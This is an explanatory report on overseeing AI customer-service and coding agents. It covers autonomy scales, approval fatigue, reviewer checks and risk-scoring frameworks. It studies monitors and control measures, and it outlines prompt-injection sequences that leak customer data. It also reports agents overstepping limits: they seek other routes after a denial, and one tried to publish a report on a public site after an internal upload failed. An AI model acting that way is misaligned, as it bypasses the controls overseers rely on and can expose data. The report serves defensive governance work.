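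### Boundaries that need judgement

Some useful rules can't be expressed as a number. "Escalate if the customer seems vulnerable" might cover a recently bereaved customer, or one who is confused about what they ordered. Replacing this rule with a list of keywords would make it testable but worse. If the list included "funeral", an ordinary order for funeral flowers would go to an employee, while a frightened customer who used none of the listed words would stay with the agent.

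Fixed rules produce the same result every time, and a tester can find the exact point at which they apply. But they miss cases that their author didn't foresee, and people can learn to stay just inside them. A rule that needs judgement can cover those cases, but small changes in a customer's wording may change the outcome. It is still worth having if the retailer documents how it expects the agent to apply it.

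The World Economic Forum recommends "gold standard" examples and wants subject matter experts to help set performance thresholds, identify edge cases and decide when a person should review a case. For the retailer, the record could include:

- the purpose of the rule and the person who decides what it means
- past tickets that experienced employees have labelled, including near misses, with reasons
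- how often those employees disagreed with each other
- the highest acceptable rates of missed cases and false alarms
- what the agent should do when the signs are unclear.

Suppose employees label 200 tickets and judge 40 of the customers vulnerable. The retailer requires the agent to escalate at least 38 of those 40, and no more than 16 of the other 160. An agent that escalates 38 of the 40 catches 95% of them, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 99%, so the record should give the number of examples as well as the percentage.

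The limit on false alarms also has a different effect in daily use, where few tickets come from vulnerable customers. If 2% of the 2,000 daily tickets do, the agent should escalate about 38 of those 40. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would also escalate 196 of the other 1,960, and the employees who receive the escalated tickets may start to skim them. The retailer might prefer a stricter limit on false alarms, even if the agent then misses another case or two.

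An agent's judgement is safest when it can only make the agent more cautious. The retailer could let the agent escalate a $20 refund to an employee because a customer seems distressed, but not let it refund more than $100 for the same reason. A customer who faked distress would then reach an employee, but couldn't get a larger refund from the agent.

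## Stating how far an agent acts without a person

Under the retailer's rules, an employee approves refunds above $100. The rules don't yet cover what the agent does when that employee is off sick, or when the agent starts making twice as many mistakes as usual. Autonomy conditions cover these cases by stating when the agent may act alone, what takes that freedom away and what restores it. Before writing them, a company needs a scale for describing how much freedom the agent has, and the EU AI Act doesn't supply one.

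### The main scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels of autonomy after the role of the agent's user. IMDA cites their work for its own four degrees of human involvement, but the two scales don't match everywhere.

| Level in Feng and colleagues | What the person does | Nearest degree in IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work, while the agent helps on request | "Agent proposes, human operates": the person approves every action |
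| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | "Agent and human collaborate": the person approves significant steps, such as payments, and can take over or pause the agent |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, perhaps with no way to take over | None |
| 4. Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles, such as a missing password | "Agent operates, human approves": the person approves only critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount |
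| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent down | "Agent operates, human observes": the person approves nothing but may audit afterwards |

The retailer's agent as a whole is at level 4 and at IMDA's third degree. The two scales classify a $60 refund, which the agent issues alone, differently. The refund fits IMDA's top degree because nobody approves it. It doesn't fit the observer level, where a person can only switch the agent off, because the retailer's employees can cancel a refund until the nightly payment run. Neither scale has a level for a refund above $500, which the agent may not issue.

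Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the retailer's agent, that is the customer, who approves nothing. Someone who applied the definition literally would rate the agent's autonomy by the customer's involvement and ignore the employee who approves refunds. The record should therefore name the person whose involvement the level describes.

It should also name the scale, because a "4" alone could mean the second-highest of these five levels or the highest level on a four-level scale. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft profile, for example, has four tiers.

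### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. They illustrate this with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the operator level, the person does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports. At the consultant level, the agent asks what the person wants from the final report. At the approver level, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. At the observer level, it produces the whole report, including the data analysis, without asking anything.

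If the designer decides how much autonomy an agent has, a company can't justify a high level merely by pointing to a strong model. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied sessions with its coding agent Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls from its customers' own agents. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, but many users switched this off. The model also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions.

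Some of Anthropic's data supports the design view. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if capability alone determined autonomy, one would expect a jump at each release.

The two positions are compatible if the designer sets a ceiling and users determine how far below it the agent operates. The record then needs two entries, one for the highest level the system permits and one for the level observed in the logs. If users can change the ceiling in the settings, it is only a default.

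### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent stays at or below a particular level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, although renewal might be quick after a minor change.

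To test an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation":

1. Choose a threshold for success on a set of tasks.
2. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5.
3. Otherwise, repeat the tasks with a person who gives approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold.
4. Assign a level according to the help that the agent needed.

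This test doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. An agent that never asks for help but often fails would miss the threshold in the unassisted round and receive a lower autonomy level, even though its designers never meant it to involve a person.

Certificates face other objections. Anthropic's findings suggest that tests before deployment can't fully predict how people will use an agent. The World Economic Forum warns that a system made entirely of certified components can still breach policy because of how those components behave together. And an agent whose tool servers change every few weeks would keep needing its certificate renewed.

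Companies can still adopt the renewal rule internally. If the retailer gives its agent a new tool, the old autonomy level should lapse until someone confirms it. IMDA similarly suggests a light review for small changes to prompts and a full governance review for changes to autonomy.

### Writing conditions for each action

A single autonomy level for a whole agent hides how much its autonomy varies between tasks. IMDA describes an agent that the software company Dayos uses for its own IT tickets. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Any single label would be wrong for at least 40% of the tickets. When sorting the ticket types, Dayos considered severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically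 review each step.

Approvals can also differ in how long they last. By default, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A record that listed both actions only as "requires approval" would omit this difference.

For the retailer's small refunds, a complete autonomy condition might look like this:

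| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | The agent acts alone, and an employee audits 20 of the day's refunds before the nightly payment run |
| When it applies | The order belongs to the customer who wrote, and the retailer has tested the agent on that type of product |
| What lowers it for one ticket | An unfamiliar product or language, or a photo that doesn't match the order |
| What lowers it for all refunds | More than 8 errors in the last 200 audited refunds, 24 hours without an audit, or a new version of the model or refund tool |
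| Lower level | An employee approves every refund |
| What raises the limit | 300 larger refunds in which the agent's proposal matches an employee's independent decision |
| Who decides | The system lowers the level automatically; the head of customer service and the risk owner must agree to raise it |
| If no one answers | The refund waits, the customer learns that a person will reply, and the head of customer service gets the request after four hours |

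The error threshold is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting faults quickly. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a batch of 200 contains more than eight errors only about 2% of the time. If the error rate rises to 6%, that happens about 85% of the time. But at 20 audits a day, a batch takes ten days to collect, so a moderate fault could continue for more than a week. A fault that made half of all refunds wrong would cross the threshold on the first day.

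The agent's own judgment shouldn't be the only test of whether a task is unfamiliar. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A fixed check outside the model, such as a list of tested product types, is cruder but easier to verify.

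Evidence for raising a limit has to be independent of the approvals. To raise the limit from $100 to $150, the retailer could take 300 refunds in that range and have an employee decide each one without seeing the agent's proposal. If the agent matched the employee every time, their true disagreement rate is probably below 1%. Three hundred ordinary approvals would be weaker evidence because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out, people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

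The record should also specify who can change the agent's autonomy settings, because users otherwise give agents more autonomy one approval at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

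IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no supervisor can be reached. This suits refunds, where the customer waits longer but the company loses no money. It would be a bad rule for the hand-off tool, since a customer who needs a person would be stuck with the agent.

The agent also needs an instruction for what to do after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other routes after a denial, and its participants described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Similarly, the retailer could have its agent hand a ticket to a person once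 the refund tool has rejected three requests on it.

### Whether anyone has time to review

Stated oversight is only useful if someone can carry it out. Suppose the retailer decided that employees should review all 8,000 daily tool calls at 30 seconds each:

8,000 × 30 seconds = 240,000 seconds, or about 67 hours

That is more than eight full shifts every day, without breaks. Reviewing only the 60 refunds that need approval takes two hours, at two minutes each. The daily audit of 20 small refunds adds 40 minutes.

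The estimate has to cover everything that reaches the reviewers. If the agent also escalated 234 tickets a day from possibly vulnerable customers, as in the earlier example with a 10% false-alarm rate, and each took five minutes, that would add 19.5 hours of work a day. The estimate also has to account for timing, because if half of the 60 refunds arrived in the same hour, they would occupy one employee for that whole hour.

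The fallback needs staff as well. If errors force every refund back to an employee, approvals rise from 60 to 160 a day and take more than five hours instead of two. Without enough staff, the refunds will queue, and someone will be tempted to switch the agent's autonomy back on before fixing the fault.

A review schedule that works arithmetically can still fail because reviewers' attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second system's reviewer is primed to click "approve". Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before a visible failure.

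### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, whose users see more approval requests than the retailer's employees would. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but this proves little alone because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

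Auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

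*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared step-by-step approval, an automatic mode, and permission policies that participants wrote themselves. Among the first 94 participants, the self-written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, though the larger sample gave a similar result. People using step-by-step approval still allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

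This result should worry anyone writing an agent record, because the record is also a set of rules that people write in advance. A company can at least test its rules on past cases before relying on them. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of bad action, so the retailer can't assume its own staff would match either catch rate.

Poorly designed requests also make careful review difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the request didn't explain enough. For instance, a request might show a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Because the reports only cover cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often approval prevented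 it.

People who rely less on approvals may still be supervising. In Anthropic's February study, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It could also mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The pattern may not carry over to customer service, because software is unusually easy to test, while a polite but wrong email looks much like a correct one.

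### Approval at every step or fewer checkpoints

Requiring a person to approve every step has serious advantages. The company doesn't have to predict which actions will matter, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may struggle to identify consequential actions. A person can stop a mistake before it takes effect, and it is clear who allowed each action. Feng and colleagues also consider the lowest level of autonomy well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise. If an agent takes 20 actions a day in a hospital pharmacy, reviewing all of them may be practical.

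The argument for fewer checkpoints is that people pay less attention to each approval when there are many. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the same concern and also discusses attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. People also seem to think harder about larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions, although part of the gap may come from differences in taste about how to do a task.

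Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that pass through the chosen checkpoints, *f* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *e* the share of all harmful actions that reviewers catch when they must approve every action. Using fewer checkpoints stops more harmful actions if *c* × *f* > *e*. With Anthropic's early-session rate of 17% for *f* and its late-session rate of 5% for *e*, the checkpoints need to cover about 30% of harmful actions to stop more than approving every action would.

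For the retailer, 60 well-chosen approvals are probably better than 8,000 hurried ones. But at a catch rate of 17%, reviewers would still miss five out of six harmful actions, so the refund tool's own limits have to prevent much of the harm. Anthropic's testers also did worst after 50 requests, fewer than the 60 here. Approving a refund differs from approving a command, but it would still be sensible to divide the requests among three employees, or at least into several short sessions.

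IMDA advises keeping approval requests short while making the risk clear, letting people edit an agent's plan when a yes or no isn't enough, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. The retailer's request could show the order, the customer's photo, the amount and any refunds from the past 30 days, with a link to the full conversation.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very short response times may indicate that people are approving actions without properly reviewing them. Response times are fairly easy to interpret. If an employee clears all 60 refunds in 15 minutes, they spent an average of 15 seconds on each instead of the planned two minutes.

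Override rates are harder to interpret. If 2% of the agent's refund requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects about one a day, so a week of their decisions looks almost the same as a week from a careless reviewer who rejects none. Setting a minimum number of rejections would only encourage reviewers to refuse valid refunds.

Planted errors give a clearer signal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests inserting known mistakes into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, and the World Economic Forum recommends regular exercises using cases with known correct answers. The retailer could add one false refund request each working day and have its system cancel that request whatever the employee decided. An employee who caught 18 of 20 in a month would probably have a true catch rate between about 70% and 97%. An employee who caught only three would need a lighter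 workload, better information or a different job, and the retailer should recheck that month's approvals.

The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so they keep the skill to judge the AI's work. It also recommends that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from approving it. If the retailer pays its refund reviewers a bonus for closing tickets quickly, they have a financial incentive to approve refunds.

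## From the record to a risk assessment

In a risk assessment, an organization uses an agent's record to decide whether to run the agent, and within which limits. Suppose the retailer is choosing between two versions of its customer-service agent, built on the same model. The open version has the web fetch tool and no daily limit on refunds. The restricted version doesn't have the web fetch tool, and its refund tool enforces the cap of $5,000 in any 24 hours. To keep the comparison simple, neither version has the separate limit of 200 refunds a day. A useful method should show how the risks of the two versions differ, and roughly by how much.

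### Which entries feed which judgement

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors for each. Access to external systems is on both lists, so there are nine different factors in all.

| IMDA's factor | Affects | Entry in the agent record | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Purpose and scope | Wrong refunds cost money, and wrong refusals may deny a legal right |
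| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Data classes, memory | Any customer's contact details and purchases |
| Access to external systems | Both | Systems reached | Email in both versions, the web in the open one |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Permissions | Reads records, sends email, pays refunds |
| Reversibility | Impact | Reversibility of each tool | Refunds until the nightly payment run, emails never |
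| Level of autonomy | Likelihood | Autonomy conditions | Acts alone up to $100 |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Tasks in scope | Mostly short tickets, some disputes |
| Outside provider or operator | Likelihood | Owner and version | The model comes from a supplier |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Links to other agents | One agent with five or six tools |

IMDA doesn't assign points or weights to these factors, and says the list is not exhaustive. Volume is worth adding, because a mistake that affects 1% of tickets matters more at 2,000 tickets a day than at 20. Autonomy arguably belongs on both lists. IMDA puts it under likelihood because more freedom makes an agent less predictable, but an agent that nobody checks can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

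A risk assessment needs more than the record. For example, the record can show that the agent issues refunds on its own, but tests and audits have to measure the share of wrong refunds, and the company has to decide how much error it can tolerate.

In this table, the two versions differ only in their access to external systems. The cap has no row of its own, but a careful reviewer would mention it under scope of actions.

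### Tracing sequences of actions

Some harms take several steps, so a reviewer who rates one tool at a time can miss them. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft profile proposes a graph of action sequences and their consequences. In such a graph, each point is an action or an outcome, and an arrow shows what can follow from what. The retailer could build one like this:

1. List the outcomes the company most wants to avoid, such as customer data reaching a stranger.
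2. Find the tools in the inventory that could directly cause each outcome.
3. Work backwards from those tools to whatever could start the sequence, which is often a customer's message.
4. Mark each arrow where a limit or an approval would stop the sequence.
5. Estimate the likelihood and the loss for every sequence that remains open.

Working backwards from a harmful outcome saves a lot of effort, because thirty tools allow 27,930 sequences of up to three calls, and most of them cause no harm.

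Three of the retailer's sequences are:

- planted text in a ticket → another customer's record → an email to an outside address → leaked data
- planted text on a web page → a customer's record → a web request containing the data → leaked data
- a fault in the agent → small refunds on many tickets → the nightly payment run → lost money

Removing web fetch eliminates the second sequence but not the first, and the cap interrupts the third. Unlike IMDA's factors, the graph therefore shows which harm each restriction addresses.

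The estimates in step 5 depend on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But if both are language models and the same wording fools them, the figure could be close to 10%. The graph is also limited to the sequences that someone thought of. IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker might take, partly to make such lists more complete.

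### A weighted score

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score from 0 to 100 for each action that an agent might take. The assessor breaks the agent's work into actions, describes the context of each, and chooses dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility. A language model then scores the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension, and a person can review the scores. If *s* is the score on a dimension and *u* is that dimension's weight, then for *n* dimensions:

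score = 100 × (*u*₁*s*₁ + *u*₂*s*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

When a dimension applies in several contexts, its *s* is a weighted average across them. In the sample bands, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those from 30 up to 60, and escalates those at 60 or above to a person.

Their example is a web agent that creates accounts and fills in forms. Submitting a sign-up form on an untrusted site scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user first. The action scores 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility. The paper doesn't give the scores for privacy and cascading impact, or the weights. With equal weights, the two missing scores would have to add up to 0.83:

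100 × (0.80 + 0.72 + 0.55 + 0.83) / 5 = 58

If the assessor considered consent twice as important as the other dimensions, the result would be:

100 × (2 × 0.80 + 0.72 + 0.55 + 0.83) / 6 ≈ 62

The same action on the same site would now go to a person. The weights are a policy decision, so someone in the company should approve them and the record should include them.

Weighting can also hide a serious problem. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry dimensions and 10% to dimensions specific to the action. Suppose a refund scored 0.2 on every universal and industry dimension and the maximum of 1 on those specific to refunds. Its total would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28, and the system would approve it automatically. The framework also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, and anyone who checked that figure would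 see the problem.

### Twelve dimensions and the highest score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a whole agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. It is separate from Khoo and colleagues' framework, which is also called ARC. The table shows the paper's scores for a typical tool-using agent beside illustrative scores for the retailer's two versions.

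| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Typical tool-using agent | Retailer, open | Retailer, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Enterprise-wide decisions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 | 3 | 2 |
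| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Control authority | Runs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Inference across sessions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external paths | 3 | 3 | 3 |
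| **Total** | | **25** | **28** | **27** |
| **Average** | | **2.08** | **2.33** | **2.25** |

Liu and colleagues put the tool-using agent in the high tier because it scores 3 on system reach and data egress, even though its average of 2.08 looks like medium risk. Any single 3 puts an agent in the high tier, and so does the observer level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale.

This rule exists because averaging lets harmless properties cancel out a dangerous one. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s has the same total (14) and average (1.17) as the framework's example of a knowledge assistant, which has two 2s and ten 1s. The knowledge assistant answers questions from internal documents and remembers the current session. The other agent might be able to make irreversible payments, and having no long-term memory would not make those payments recoverable.

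Dutta and Moharir found a similar contrast when they scored 13 open-source agents on a combined scale of 0 to 100. Seven of the 13 had both high autonomy and powerful tools, but only one reached the "High" band and none reached "Critical".

In Liu and colleagues' framework, the average score adds almost nothing to the assessment. It is meant to separate low risk from medium, but an agent is low-risk only if every dimension scores 1, which makes its average 1 as well. The highest score and the autonomy level are enough to determine the tier.

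The drawback of this caution is that many agents end up in the same tier. Of the framework's seven example agent types, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none are low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code completions is medium-risk, because it keeps some memory and may see confidential code. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive, and reply that flagging dangerous properties early lets developers build safeguards in time.

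That is a good argument for using the rule to decide which agents need close attention, but the rule is much less useful for choosing between two versions of one agent. Both of the retailer's versions are high-risk, and their averages differ by 0.08. Web access accounts for the whole difference, and the refund cap doesn't change any score.

A minimum rating is another way to keep a high-risk agent from getting a low score. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, multiplies a base score for what the agent does by factors for reversibility, transparency and effect on patients. An agent that retrieves information could have a base score of 2. If it directly affects patient care but is otherwise easy to reverse and understand, it scores 2 × 3 = 6. An agent that executes bounded actions with no plausible effect on patients scores 7. Ranking the second agent higher seems wrong,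 and the framework sets minimum classifications to prevent that kind of underestimate.

### Sorting the tasks instead of the agent

A company can also assess the jobs it gives an agent one by one, as Dayos did with its IT tickets in IMDA's case study. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each ticket type on three questions (how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step). The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

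| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
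| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security and permission changes | Nothing |

This is the company's own account. Dayos says it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year on licences, but the case study gives no error rates and no formula for turning the answers into tiers.

The method still has two advantages over a single rating. The company can automate the easy tasks before the agent is safe enough for the hardest ones, and staff can understand the three questions without training in risk scoring.

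Dayos describes every tier 1 action as reversible, which is a weak point because reversing an action may not undo its consequences. An administrator can reset a password again, but if the agent reset it for an impostor or granted access to the wrong person, that person may already have read confidential files. It is safer to ask whether someone can undo the consequences and how long the mistake is likely to go unnoticed, which could be two weeks, the interval between audits. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity, so a misread ticket could end up in too low a tier unless a separate check prevents it.

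### Expected loss and the worst day

For money, the retailer can do better than scores, because its record contains amounts. If 2% of the agent's 100 daily refunds are wrong and refunds average $40, the expected loss is:

0.02 × 100 × $40 = $80 a day, or about $29,000 a year

This is the same for both versions, assuming that web access doesn't change the error rate. The worst days are very different. In the open version, the fault described earlier, a $100 refund on every ticket, would cost $200,000. In the restricted version, the cap stops it at $5,000. (Both figures leave out refunds that an employee approves.)

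The expected loss helps with routine choices. If an employee spent two minutes approving each of the 100 small refunds, the work would take about 3.3 hours and cost $83 at $25 an hour. That is slightly more than the $80 a day the errors cost, even if the employee caught every one. But the expected loss doesn't show that the open version could lose $200,000 before anyone reacted. The worst-day loss is the figure to use for setting caps, arranging insurance and deciding how quickly someone must be able to switch the agent off.

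An expected loss that includes the worst day depends on that day's probability, which nobody knows for a new agent. A complete failure of the open version would add about $5 a day to the expected loss if it happened once a century, and $548 a day if it happened once a year. The restricted version's equivalent failure would add at most $14 a day over the same range, so the retailer can make a reasonable decision about it without knowing how often it will happen.

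In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from an older definition of risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a loss. Each open sequence in the retailer's graph would be one scenario. Zhao and colleagues allow several ways to summarise the losses, including the mean and the average across the worst few per cent of cases. The average of the worst cases is useful when the single worst case is so extreme that judging by it would rule out every option.

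The two calculations draw on different parts of the record:

| Input | Used for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 refunds a day, averaging $40 | Expected loss | Operating context, confirmed in the logs |
| 2% error rate | Expected loss | Audits required by the autonomy conditions |
| Refunds reversible until the nightly payment run | Expected loss | Tool inventory |
| 2,000 tickets a day | Worst day, open version | Operating context |
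| $100 limit | Worst day, open version | Decision boundary and its enforcement point |
| $5,000 cap | Worst day, restricted version | Decision boundary and its enforcement point |

Some of these inputs are less certain than others. If the 2% error rate comes from 4 errors in 200 audited refunds, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, which puts the expected loss between $20 and $200 a day. The daily audit of 20 refunds would reduce the expected loss from $80 to $64 a day if the auditor caught every erroneous refund in that sample and cancelled it in time.

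The worst-day figures depend on how the limits are enforced. If the $100 limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the refund tool would still accept up to $1,500, and the open version's worst day would be 2,000 × $1,500 = $3 million. A reviewer should calculate the worst case using only the limits that hold when the model misbehaves.

The cap also doesn't protect customer data. Both versions can read any customer's record and send email, and the customer records tool allows 3,000 calls a day. If each call returns one record, a successful attack could expose 3,000 customers' records in a day. This is now probably the most serious risk for the restricted version, so the obvious next step is to narrow that tool's permissions.

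If the open version is already running, the retailer can use its logs to predict part of the new cap's effect. The retailer can replay old refunds to find the first one the cap would have blocked, but the logs don't show what the agent would have done after being blocked. Zhao and colleagues tested two new controls that refused an action and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 agent runs was not enough to decide on either control, so they had to rerun the blocked cases from saved states.

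### How well tested the methods are

An assessment method should give similar results when different people use it, and its ratings should predict which agents cause more harm. There is little evidence on whether existing methods do either.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently, and they report no study of how often this happens. Their own examples suggest that such differences could matter. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, yet their typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, scores 1 on that dimension and falls in the medium tier. An assessor who took the rubric literally would probably give it a 3 and, under a rule that uses only the highest score, call it high-risk.

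*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) checked a different framework with a panel of three engineering managers and left properly measuring agreement as a next step. Dutta and Moharir compared two scoring formulas instead of two assessors. The formulas ranked agents fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.73), but the boundaries between categories still need human calibration.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other for 96.7%. Most disagreements concerned controls that were described in writing but had no separate evidence to inspect, such as a security scan that the documents mentioned but the release process might not enforce. Two assessors are too few to generalise from,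 but the pattern supports linking each limit in a record to the setting or test that proves it.

Checking scores against real harm is harder. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects publicly disclosed failures and warns that its counts can't show how common incidents are or whether controls work. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble, and companies seldom report the attacks their controls stopped. A proper test would rate a group of agents in advance, then compare their incidents per thousand actions over a year or so. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Satta Chiris and Mishra report such a test, and Khoo and colleagues leave validating their risks and controls to future work.

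Decimal places are misleading when the evidence is this thin. *Recursive Governance* (2026) lists risk scores for 17 simulated agents in a bank, including 18.00 for one that normalises market data and 18.20 for one that calculates exposure to trading partners. The published figures fit the formula 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*, where the letters are the table's column headings and *I* and *A* are whole numbers. If a second assessor rated the exposure agent's *A* as 4 instead of 3, its score would rise from 18.20 to 23.00, a change 24 times as large as the gap between the two agents.

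Precise scores are a problem when people act on small differences, for example by reviewing an agent that scores 18.20 and skipping one that scores 18.00. A better assessment reports a broad band, the two or three entries that put the agent there, and how the band would change if a doubtful entry were wrong. Numbers in real units, such as dollars a day, can be just as uncertain, but someone can check them against the accounts later.

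### How much detail to record

The World Economic Forum lets the detail of its profile vary with the risk. A company needs some record of the agent before it can assess that risk, so it can start with a short one and use it to decide how much more to record. A short record is enough for this because finding out that an agent could do serious harm takes far less information than working out how likely the harm is.

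Khoo and colleagues suggest simple forms or checklists on which developers declare what their system can do, and which a central team then validates. For the first pass, eight questions are probably enough:

- Can the agent move money or commit the company to anything?
- Can it read personal or confidential data?
- Does it read text written by people outside the company?
- Can it send anything outside the company?
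- Can it do anything whose consequences nobody can undo?
- Does any of its output take effect before a person sees it?
- Can it run code, control a browser or acquire new tools?
- Does it make or influence decisions about individual people?

The developer answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". Dutta and Moharir's format also permits unknown fields, which makes it easier to start a record with incomplete information. In a first pass, "don't know" should count as "yes", because otherwise developers will have a reason not to find out. A wrong "yes" wastes a few hours on paperwork, which is less serious than the dangerous agent that a wrong "no" can leave unexamined.

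The record for an agent with eight "no" answers, such as one that sorts internal meeting notes for an employee to read, needs little more than an owner, a purpose and a list of tools. The central team should still check a sample of these agents, since developers have an incentive to answer "no". Each "yes" needs full detail on the tools and decisions behind it, but the rest of the record can stay short. The retailer's record needs complete entries for refunds, email and customer records, but only a few lines on the hand-off tool, mostly about what happens if it fails.

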